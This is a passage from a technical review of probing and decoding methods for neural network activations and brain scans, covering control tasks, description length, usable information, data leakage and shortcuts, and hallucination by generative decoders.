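Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe for parts of speech reaches 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The second layer is barely more accurate than the untrained LSTM, but its selectivity is 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that succeeds there depends less on memorised words.

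The same figures show a weakness of the method. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 71.2%, 65.2% and 75.7% for one kind of probe on three representations. If the control score measured only what the probe can learn by itself, it would not depend on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the score measures only this, after finding that a probe that prompts the language model got 74.48% on random tags. A high control score may mean that the probe has a large capacity, or that words are easy to identify from the activations.

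A control task also has to match the shortcut available in the data. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs, which omits that the inputs must recur for the tasks to work. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea more carefully. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched, or copied, into another run. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which keeps the position's success rate but breaks the link to individual activations. Probes are scored by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen success above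 a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-scoring probe because it gives the tightest bound on mutual information. They reject the idea that a probe should be bad at memorising, and they see no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation encoding the structure.

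They also object to the design of control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has a single tag, so the task lacks the ambiguity of real language. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are poor at lookup, even though knowing a language involves memorising a lot of vocabulary.

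The two sides interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, when the correct tag is singular. They suspect that the probe combined separate signs of plurals and of names, which the model itself may not do. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead on average.

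How powerful the decoder should be depends on the claim. The best available probe is the right tool for testing whether information is present, although for whole sentences the answer is known in advance, since the activations hold exactly as much information as the sentence. A claim that information is accessible includes some limit on the decoder, and searching for the best probe removes that limit.

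### Gain over the word alone

Instead of a control task, Pimentel and colleagues use a control function c, which strips an activation R of everything except the identity of the word. The gain is the extra information about the label T in the full activation:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The activations came from a multilingual version of BERT, and the control was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. By the data-processing inequality, the gain in information about the probed property from using the activations instead of the control cannot be negative. The gain was estimated by replacing the entropy that remains given each representation with the held-out cross-entropy of a neural probe, chosen from 50 candidates.

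For parts of speech, this is the comparison in which BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages. The estimated gain ranged from −0.13 bits in Turkish to 0.27 bits in Korean. It can be negative because each probe has its own divergence. Writing D_R for the divergence of the probe on BERT and D_c for that of the probe on fastText,

estimated gain = true gain + D_c − D_R.

In Turkish the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so the estimated gain from BERT was −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe, sampling error aside. The negative estimate reflects the probes and the amount of training data, and is not evidence that BERT's activations hold less information.

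A further control in the same experiment replaced the fastText vectors with arbitrary codes, one per word. As long as no two words share a vector or a code, both controls identify the word and so carry the same information about its part of speech. Yet the Turkish cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with fastText and 0.88 with the codes. Turkish forms words by adding suffixes, so many test words had probably never occurred in training. The fastText vector of a new word resembles those of related words, but a probe cannot infer anything from an arbitrary code it has not seen in training. The difference of 0.65 bits comes entirely from how easily a probe can learn from the two inputs.

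BERT did better at dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. The estimated gain was positive in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English. Pimentel and colleagues summarise this as at most 12% more information than the control, measured as a share of the labels' total entropy, which is 4.48 bits in English. The control's word vectors already explained most of that entropy. In English they left 1.00 bit unexplained, and BERT removed more than half of that.

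Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easily information can be extracted, but they do not offer one. Several others have tried to provide one.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of learning in the score. Their score, the description length, is the number of bits that a sender who has the activations and their labels must transmit so that a receiver who has only the activations can reconstruct the labels. If both already had a trained probe, this would be the probe's total cross-entropy on the labels, in bits. Since the receiver has no probe, the description length also includes the bits needed to convey one.

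One way is to transmit the probe's weights. The variational code treats each weight as uncertain, so that a weight costs few bits if its exact value hardly matters. Its length is

divergence of the trained weight distribution from an agreed prior + average cross-entropy of the labels in total bits.

The online code transmits no weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next block. Both sides then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process for each remaining block.

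Suppose 1,000 labels, each with four possible values, are encoded in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block is encoded without a probe, at 2 bits per label. With representation A, a probe trained on the first 100 labels encodes the second block at 0.3 bits per label, and one trained on the first 500 encodes the third at 0.2. The total is 200 + 120 + 100 = 420 bits. With representation B, the corresponding rates are 1.5 and 0.2, so the total is 200 + 600 + 100 = 900 bits. The final probes are equally good, but B's description length is more than twice A's because a probe needs more data to learn from B.

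Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in percent and the variational code length in kilobits. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on the sentence.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
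| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags but needs a much longer code for them. Voita and Titov describe the accuracy as wrong here, which is a little unfair, because the random tags really are more predictable from word vectors. A word completely determines its random tag but not always its real one. The random tags are also harder to learn, because each has to be memorised separately, and only the code length reflects this. They also required a larger probe. After the variational method had removed unnecessary units, 33 and 49 inputs to the second and third sets of weights remained for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

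Code lengths were also more stable than accuracies. Changing the random seed reversed the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by code length. Code lengths can still be misleading, though. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for a partly random copy of ELMo than for ELMo itself (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits). The online code and accuracy both gave the opposite order.

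The online code is easy to add to an ordinary experiment but requires training about ten probes on growing subsets of the data. The variational code requires a special kind of probe, a prior over its weights and long training. Both code lengths depend on the size of the dataset and the type of probe, so they can be compared only within one set-up. A long code can mean either that the labels are hard to learn from the activations or that the activations carry little information about the labels.

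### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) includes the decoder's limits in its definition of information. Its motivating example is an encrypted message containing an opponent's plans. The message has high mutual information with the plans, but someone who cannot break the code can learn nothing from it.

Let V be a class of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, give the definition in a compact form:

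I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Here H_V(T|R) is the lowest cross-entropy that a decoder in V can achieve with the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest achievable without the activation. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Under certain restrictions on V, usable information reduces to the coefficient of determination, R².

Usable information is calculated in the same way as the cross-entropy lower bound on mutual information, but the result means something different. When a linear probe yields 0.5 bits, the mutual information might be far higher. But if no linear probe does better, 0.5 bits is exactly the information that linear probes can use.

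### The parity of two bits

Suppose an activation consists of two independent fair bits, a and b, and the label T is their parity, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. The activation determines T completely, so the mutual information between them is also 1 bit.

Logistic regression computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives T = 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

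This is the same-or-different task from the previous section in another notation. As there, the scores of the two cases with T = 0 have the same total as those of the two with T = 1, here w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so the average score is the same for both labels. Call it m. The loss on one example is log₂(1 + e^s) if T is 0 and log₂(1 + e^(−s)) if T is 1. Both functions curve upwards, so spreading the scores around their average can only raise the average loss. The overall cross-entropy is therefore at least

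½ log₂(1 + e^m) + ½ log₂(1 + e^(−m)).

This is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1 bit. The decoder can reach this value by setting all its weights to zero, which is equivalent to guessing. The usable information under logistic regression is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

In a network with two hidden ReLU units, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₁ − 2h₂ is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. With the score 20(h₁ − 2h₂) − 10, the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99995, for a cross-entropy of about 0.00007 bits. Larger weights bring the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for this class is 1 bit.

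Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing, which makes it suitable for comparing layers. If a layer of the network being studied computed h₁ and h₂, that layer would have 1 bit of usable information for logistic regression instead of none. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, the counterpart of gain, which measures what an activation adds beyond another variable for a given class of decoders. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for individual examples, which is negative when the decoder would have done better by ignoring the input.

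Usable information does not show whether the network or the decoder computed the result. In the example, the activation only stores two bits, and the nonlinear decoder computes their parity. The score would still be 1 bit if the network had computed the parity. Flexible maps in causal tests raise a similar problem. The definition also requires the researcher to choose V, and no theory dictates the choice. Finally, it refers to the best decoder in V, which an experiment with finite training data may not find.

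### Information for a learner with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell accept that unlimited data makes probing pointless, so they include the amount of data in their definition of information. They model a probe as a Bayesian agent that starts with a prior over parameter values and updates it on N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is the agent's cross-entropy for T without the activation minus its cross-entropy with it, both averaged using the true frequencies. Before the agent sees any data, this value is zero if the prior favours no particular relation between activations and labels. With more data, it approaches mutual information if the agent's model class includes the true relation, and usable information for that class if it does not (under some technical conditions).

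Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose two fair bits X and Y are independent, but an agent believes they match with probability ⅔. Without Y, the agent gives each value of X a probability of ½, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit. With Y, it gives the true value of X a probability of ⅔ half the time and ⅓ the other half, so its cross-entropy is 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits. This correctly reflects that knowing Y makes the agent's predictions worse, whereas a negative value in a gain estimate is an error.

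Pimentel and Cotterell observed this with real activations. When training data was very scarce, the agent predicted labels worse with BERT's activations than with label frequencies alone. With plenty of English data, a related model called ALBERT made the most information available. Such an analysis produces a curve over N, which shows how quickly a decoder learns and the level it finally reaches. However, the researcher has to specify a prior and, for a neural probe, approximate the exact definition's average over all parameter values.

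### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the learnable structure in data from its unpredictable part. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and take the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with it.

Epiplexity is the length of that program, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that always assigns each outcome a probability of ½.

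Finzi and colleagues designed the measure for choosing training data, but *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) states a conditional version that would fit probing. This would be the length of the best time-limited program that predicts the labels from the activations, so it would measure how much a decoder has to contain. A low value could mean that a simple rule recovers the labels from the activations, or that the activations don't help and the best program is a short one that ignores them. A researcher would also need the remaining entropy to tell these cases apart.

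Nobody can search all programs, so in practice researchers must estimate epiplexity from how a network learns. A rough estimate is the area under the training-loss curve above the final loss. In the example with 1,000 labels, this gives 420 − 200 = 220 bits for representation A and 900 − 200 = 700 bits for B. Voita and Titov had already split their online code length in this way to estimate the part due to the probe. A more rigorous estimate adds up the divergences between a teacher network and a student network during training.

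Approximations that take less computation can fail to reflect how well any particular label can be predicted. Vivekananda and colleagues analyse a formula that scores a representation by how a fixed observer predicts it. They prove that two representations can have identical scores even when a linear classifier is perfect on one and at chance on the other. In their image experiments, the representation that an observer predicted best did not give the highest accuracy on most classification tests.

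### What to report

All these measures depend on the decoder, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of how it was obtained. A paper should state the class of decoders, including the number of layers and units, any bottleneck and any penalty on large weights. It should also state which activations the decoder received, since some probes in *Reasoning Theater* received activations from one position and others from many.

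A probe's score should be reported with the number of training examples and the number of distinct items among them, because a probe can memorise words, questions or board positions that recur. A learning curve is better than a single score and takes little extra work, since computing the online code requires training the same series of probes.

The most useful addition is a curve of score against capacity, from a linear probe with a narrow bottleneck to the largest network that still improves held-out cross-entropy. It should include the control task and the untrained baseline at each point. For parts of speech in ELMo, the curve is almost flat, rising from 97.0% with a bottleneck of ten numbers to 97.3% with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. This supports the claim that the information is easy to access. For dependencies between words, accuracy rises from 89.0% with a bilinear probe to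 93.9% with two hidden layers, while the control score rises from 82.4% to 92.0%. The larger probe may have found syntax stored in a nonlinear form, or it may have learned more of the task by itself, and these scores are not enough to determine which.

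## How do leakage and shortcuts in the data make a decoder look better?

Even a decoder with limited capacity, such as a linear probe, can score well for the wrong reason if its test data repeat something from its training data, or if some other property of the input predicts the label. An ordinary held-out score doesn't reveal this, because the held-out examples contain the repeated material and the same predictive property.

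### How each kind of leak lowers the error

A duplicate is an item that occurs in both the training set and the test set. A decoder that has memorised its training items gets duplicates right whatever the activations represent, as long as it can recognise the items. If 30% of test items are duplicates and the decoder is right on half of the others, its measured accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%, although it would be 50% on new items. Near-duplicates have a similar effect. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) inspected the film clips from an earlier brain-decoding experiment and found that many test frames were nearly identical to training frames, probably because neighbouring frames had been divided between the two sets. Researchers can also create near-duplicates by processing data before they split it. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang,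 Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, mentions one study in which researchers made altered copies of the recordings before the split and another in which they cut each recording into segments before the split.

If training and test items come from the same categories, a decoder can score well by identifying an item's category and returning that category's average. Suppose 80% of the variance in the targets lies between categories and 20% within them. Returning the average of the right category gives an FVE of 0.80, although the decoder has recovered nothing about the individual item beyond its category. That score is evidence that the decoder can identify the category, but not that it can reconstruct any item.

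Training and test items can also share a source, such as a document, a game or a recording session. Features common to items from one source, like an author's vocabulary or a slow drift in a sensor, let the decoder identify the source and repeat the label it learned there. In one dataset of EEG recordings (electrical signals from the scalp), volunteers viewed pictures of 40 classes in blocks, one class at a time, so a decoder that can estimate roughly when a recording was made can also identify the class.

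Researchers who choose among results after seeing the targets lower the error without improving the decoder. A pipeline that ignores its input and draws a picture at random from one of 40 equally common categories gets the category right 2.5% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts and a researcher keeps the one most like the target, the rate rises to 1 − (39/40)⁵ = 11.9%. Reporting only the layer with the best test score is the same kind of selection.

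Finally, another property of the examples may correlate with the label. If 90% of the positive examples are long and 90% of the negative ones are short, a decoder that uses only length is right 90% of the time.

Duplicates shared between training and test data, and selecting a decoder using test data, invalidate the lower bound on mutual information, because the bound requires test examples that are new to the decoder and were not used to choose it. The bound still holds when the label correlates with another property, such as length. In that case the activations do carry that much information about the label in this dataset, but the information comes from length and would disappear in a dataset where length and label were unrelated.

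### Image reconstruction from brain scans

Shirakawa and colleagues looked most closely at reconstructing pictures from brain scans, where shared categories and selection both inflated results. The pipeline is the same as for a network, with the scan in place of the activation. An inverse model rebuilds the picture that a volunteer was looking at. A regression, which they call the translator, predicts a vector of image features from the scan, and a generator turns those features into a picture.

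They re-ran Takagi and Nishimoto's method and another called Brain-Diffuser. Both predict the features of CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions as comparable vectors, and pass them to a diffusion model that generates realistic pictures. For comparison, they used an older method, iCNN, which predicts the features of the image classifier VGG19 and searches for a picture that produces them.

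All three did well on the Natural Scene Dataset (NSD), which has 30,000 scans per volunteer. Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and content of the test pictures. Shirakawa and colleagues then tested the methods on another dataset, Deeprecon. Its test photographs come from categories absent from its training set, and its test pictures also include simple geometric shapes. They collected captions for the training pictures for the CLIP-based methods to use. Both of these methods still produced realistic pictures, even when the volunteer had been looking at a plain shape, but the pictures were far less accurate. Deeprecon has only about 8,000 scans per volunteer, which might explain part of the decline, but iCNN worked from the same scans and gave faithful results on both datasets.

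The NSD pictures are much less varied than you would expect from their number. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP features of the captions onto a plane, they saw about 40 clusters and could describe each in one word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Training and test pictures lay in the same clusters. Using a measure of visual similarity, they also found training pictures that closely matched the test pictures in both subject and layout.

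A decoder that recovered only which of the 40 clusters a picture belonged to would have at most log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits about the picture, while picking one picture out of 8,860 takes 13.1 bits. To test whether the translators could pick out the right picture, Shirakawa and colleagues compared each predicted vector with 8,860 candidates: the test picture's own vector and those of all 8,859 training pictures. With CLIP features, the true picture came first in nearly 0% of cases. The test is hard because the translator had trained on every candidate except the true one, and many of them resemble the test picture. It is not impossible, since features from the middle layers of VGG19, predicted from the same volunteer's scans, achieved moderate accuracy.

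They then removed whole clusters from training. For example, to predict the features of skiing pictures, the translator trained on everything except skiing, while a control trained on the same number of pictures, including some of skiing. A prediction counted as correct if it was more similar to its own cluster's average than to any other cluster's. Accuracy fell sharply for every cluster, often to 0%. Many predictions moved into clusters that the translator had trained on, so it had worked mainly as a classifier.

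Yet the same predictions often scored above chance on pairwise identification, a standard measure in this field. A prediction counts as correct if it is more similar to the features of the true picture than to those of another test picture, so guessing gives 50%. A prediction for a picture of skiing may fall in the surfing cluster and still be closer to skiing than to giraffes.

Pairwise scores can be high even when a decoder recovers only the category. Suppose that the test set has k equally common categories, and that the decoder is at chance against a distractor from the same category but beats one from another category with probability q. In a large test set, a random distractor comes from the same category with probability 1/k, so

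pairwise accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q.

With q = 1, pairwise accuracy is 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and 98.75% for forty, so a pairwise accuracy of 95% is not evidence that the decoder recovered anything specific to the picture.

Shirakawa and colleagues also tested scans that carried no information about the pictures. For each voxel, one of the small volumes that make up a scan, they shuffled the values among the test pictures, independently of the other voxels. They then ran Takagi and Nishimoto's method on the shuffled scans and, as in the original study, generated five images per test picture and kept the one most similar to the target. Some of the selected images looked convincing. The pipeline can produce only a limited range of content, and the diffusion model makes all of it look realistic, so the best of five will sometimes resemble the target. These are only examples,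 so they show that convincing images can arise without any signal, but not how often. Selection does not explain Brain-Diffuser's good results on NSD, because that study did not choose its images this way. The shared clusters are a more likely explanation for those results.

### Why ridge regression stays close to its training targets

A short derivation shows why a translator can fail on new kinds of picture whatever the scan contains. Let X be the matrix whose N rows are the training scans, and Y the matrix whose N rows are the matching feature vectors. Ridge regression looks for the weight matrix W that minimises the squared error of the predictions XW plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀY, so

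W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

The prediction for a new scan x is Wᵀx. Because XᵀX + λI is symmetric, transposing W gives

ŷ = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x = Yᵀm = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x is a list of N numbers and y₁ to y_N are the training targets. The new scan affects only the numbers in m, so every prediction is a weighted sum of training targets. For example, if the third feature is 0 in every training target, it is 0 in every prediction, and the regression cannot predict a picture with features (0, 0, 1). Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

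Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula strictly rules out some outputs only when there are fewer training targets than feature dimensions. With more targets, some set of weights can usually produce any vector, so in practice the penalty λ limits the outputs. If the targets form tight clusters, reaching a point far from the cluster averages takes large positive and negative weights that nearly cancel. The penalty suppresses large weights, so the predictions stay close to weighted sums of the cluster averages. One sign of this is that the predictions vary in far fewer directions than the true targets do.

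The derivation assumes that the translator predicts every feature from the same voxels. If a researcher selects different voxels for each feature, the weights in m differ between features, and the predictions can become more independent. The derivation also covers only linear translators. Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that nonlinear translators may be even more prone to collapse, while Zhang and colleagues treat the argument only as a rule of thumb for them.

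Solving the problem requires more kinds of picture, not just more scans of the same kinds. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the number of clusters. The regression never identified a new cluster when it had trained on only a few, but after training on many it identified new clusters as reliably as the ones it had trained on. The number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, which suggests that the training data have to cover every dimension but not every combination of values.

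### Running the decoder on the wrong scan

Zhang and colleagues build on the shuffled-scan experiment to propose a null-signal run as a general control. The researcher runs the trained pipeline on the scan from a different trial and keeps everything else the same, including the generator's random seeds. The drop in score measures how much the result depends on having the right scan. Using a real scan has an advantage over shuffling each voxel separately, because shuffling destroys the correlations between voxels and produces patterns unlike any the pipeline normally receives.

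A between-category null gives the decoder the scan of any other picture, while a within-category null gives it the scan of a different picture from the same category. A decoder that recovers only which of ten equally distinct categories a picture belongs to would have a pairwise accuracy of 95%. Its accuracy would stay at 95% under the within-category null, so the category accounts for all 45 points above chance. Under the between-category null, its accuracy would fall to 50%, which might look like proof that the decoder reconstructs the picture.

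Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated this control on independent data. They also caution that a drop under the within-category null shows only that the output contains some information specific to the picture, not that its visual details are accurate.

### Position, surface form and wording in language models

Shortcuts in language models often come from the text itself. For example, position could help a probe predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers copy it into another run, as discussed in the previous section. The table gives the average scores over 25 tasks from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, for the real labels and the two controls. The scores are AUROC, the same ranking measure as before, on which guessing gets 0.5.

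| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The random labels show that a linear probe can recover position to some extent, but the shuffled labels show that this helps very little on the real task. The exception is one cause-and-effect task, where Qwen's probe scored 0.524, slightly below its random-label control.

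Activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so each chain's activations all went into either the training set or the test set. Llama had 185 activations per question on average, so a random split would have put close neighbours of almost every test activation in the training set. When the probes were tested on tasks they had not been trained on, Llama's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.66, but the score was still above 0.5 for 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. This suggests that the probes detect information that is partly shared between tasks and partly specific to each.

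Surface differences are a particular problem when a probe compares two collections of text. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The probe learns to separate the model's activations on suspect questions from those on reference questions that the model cannot have seen. If the reference questions are newer, they also differ in topic and vocabulary, and the probe can use those differences. Braun cites an earlier probe with an AUROC of 0.698 on texts split by date. The same probe reached only 0.540 and 0.519 on models whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data, where the two sets did not differ in date. The models differed too, so dates may not explain the whole gap.

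Braun therefore requires the two sets to be exchangeable, meaning that if the model had seen neither, someone with only the text could do no better than guess which set it came from. An input-only classifier can check this. Braun's classifier uses character sequences, simple counts such as length and the share of digits, averaged word embeddings, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

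A probe can outperform a classifier simply because the classifier learned poorly, so the difference in their accuracy doesn't reliably measure memory. In Braun's simulations without contamination, a test based on this difference gave false alarms 3% of the time when the classifier had 96 inputs and 99% of the time when it had 1,200, because the classifier learned less well with more inputs and the same number of examples. Estimates of gain over a control have the same weakness.

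Braun's alternative measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and corrects this using the same measurement on two halves of the reference set, neither of which the model has seen. After Braun accounted for the uncertainty in this correction, the only apparently significant result on real models went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745. The method found no contamination even in the models with benchmark questions deliberately added, so it may be too weak to detect one or two exposures.

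The wording of prompts can matter as much as their content. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common way to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers average the model's activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use, and check how well the resulting direction separates other prompts. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and used all 36 pairings with identical task text. Two directions built with the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different framings, the similarity was 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Good results on new tasks are therefore weak evidence that a direction will work with new wordings, because the training and test prompts share the same wording.

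Changing the framing could reverse a conclusion about the models. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one combination and −0.82 with another that differed only in how it described ordinary use. Four models are very few for a correlation, but positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families.

The prompts used for scoring also contained a shortcut. One class consisted of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and a classifier given only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Its score is not directly comparable with those of the directions, because only the classifier was trained on the labels. Noël's fairer control randomly flips the sign of each example's contribution to the direction, which removes the direction's meaning, and then picks the best layer as the published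 analysis did. Across four models and two prompt formats, these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The published scores are therefore weak evidence that models represent that someone is testing them, though models may still do so.

### What the remedies cost

Splitting by group means keeping everything from one source on the same side of the split, such as all segments of a recording or all positions from a game. This reduces statistical precision. In most of the reasoning tasks above, tens of thousands of activations come from only 250 questions, and the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of questions. Researchers also have to know what the groups are, which may mean searching for near-duplicates. Grouping sometimes makes little difference. Noël found five repeated texts among 400 prompts, and keeping the copies together lowered the word-count classifier's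 AUROC from 0.994 to 0.993.

Wordings are also groups, and testing several of them means repeating the whole measurement. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably requires about nine wordings, assuming that the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With a single wording, even an unlimited number of test items would raise the reliability of the comparison only from 0.018 to 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1.

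Holding out categories tests a stronger claim, but it requires a separate training run for each category and leaves less data for each run. It also needs a control with the same number of training examples, like the one in the brain study. If the decoder fails on a held-out category, the activations may still contain the information, since there may have been too few training categories for the decoder to learn to extract it.

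Input-only classifiers are easy to run because they need little or nothing from the network under study. A low score rules out only the surface features that the classifier could use, and a high score doesn't prove that the probe used those features. Removing a shortcut is harder. Braun's method requires twice as many reference questions as suspect ones, and most benchmarks have no matched set. One of the few exceptions is GSM1k, a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems that its creators commissioned to match an existing benchmark in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers.

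Null-signal runs require no new recordings or retraining, but the pipeline has to process every null input, which can be slow if it includes an image generator. The within-category null also requires category labels and at least two items per category. If the researcher selects the best of five outputs, the null outputs need the same selection, or any gain from selection will be wrongly attributed to the signal. Null-signal runs cannot detect duplicates, because a decoder that recognises a repeated item still depends on receiving the right input.

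## When the decoder is a generative model, whose knowledge does it report?

A generative decoder has learned to produce realistic pictures or fluent text, so its output can be convincing even when its input contains almost no information, as with the realistic images produced from shuffled brain scans. A verbalizer is a generative decoder. If it receives the activations of a target model that has just processed the words "the currency of Japan" and outputs "yen", the answer might come from those activations or from the verbalizer's own training.

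### How a decoder fills gaps

Imagine that an activation h shows that a sentence names the city where a woman lives, but not whether the city is Paris or Nice. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

p(Paris | h) / p(Nice | h) = [p(h | Paris) / p(h | Nice)] × [p(Paris) / p(Nice)].

Both sentences produce this activation, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The second is the ratio of the two cities' frequencies, which the decoder learned from its training text. If Paris occurs nine times as often as the other city, the best possible decoder gives Paris a probability of 90% whichever city the sentence named.

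If the true value is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the activation doesn't show which, a decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs the average, 0. Its squared error is always 1, so its fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0. A generative decoder instead picks one of the two possible values at random. Its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so its FVE is −1. With images, the average of several possible pictures is a blur, so the viewer can tell that something is missing, whereas a generative decoder's picture is sharp whether or not it is right.

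### A formal limit on reconstruction

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that some invention is unavoidable when different pictures can produce the same measurement. Let x be the true picture and y = f(x) + e its measurement, where f is a known process such as blurring and e is noise below a fixed size. The feasible set of y contains every realistic picture that could have produced y. Its diameter D is the largest distance between any two of those pictures.

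If two members x and x′ are D apart and the decoder outputs z, then by the triangle inequality the distances from z to x and from z to x′ add up to at least D, so one of them is at least D/2. This holds for any decoder, because x and x′ can give exactly the same measurement.

The theorem on hallucination adds conditions that people usually want a decoder to meet. The decoder outputs only realistic pictures, its outputs for a given measurement are nearly identical, and it is consistent, meaning that measuring its output would give y to within the noise. For any size below D/2, there is then a possible true picture onto which the decoder adds a false detail of that size. This is because the output is one member of the feasible set, and the true picture could instead be another member at least D/2 away. A consistent, realistic decoder is also never wrong by more than D. The theorem proves that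 a bad case exists, but not how often it occurs.

Iagaru and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how noise and training data affect image restoration. They blurred and shrank images from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and trained networks to restore them, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The closest low-resolution images were between 0.2 and 0.4 apart. The network trained without noise restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits it had never seen. Networks trained with noise of size 0.3 and 0.6 hallucinated, and the errors were more frequent and more severe at 0.6, where the network turned a 4 into a 9, for example. Shrinking that false 9 produced an image that matched the low-resolution 4 to within the noise, so a consistency check would not have caught the error.

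Leaving digits out of the training data therefore did little harm as long as the measurement identified the picture. When noise left several digits consistent with the measurement, the network could output one it had trained on. The experiment had no matching network trained on all ten digits with the same noise, so it doesn't show how many errors the missing digits caused.

A decoder can also leave out something real. In a test on brain scans, Iagaru and colleagues pasted a cyst into an image in a way that barely changed the measurement, and a standard reconstruction network produced a scan without the cyst.

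The exact activations of a language model resemble the noiseless case, because different prompts almost certainly produce different activations. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a verbalizer must invent anything about the prompt. But a real verbalizer has learned to detect only some of the differences between activations. The other differences are effectively noise, and what it reports in those cases depends on its training.

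### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two verbalization methods. Patchscopes copies a single activation from the input's last token into a second model while that model processes a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence for it to complete. The second model needs no training if it is a copy of the model being studied. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) copies in the activations of all tokens at one layer and fine-tunes the second model to answer questions about them.

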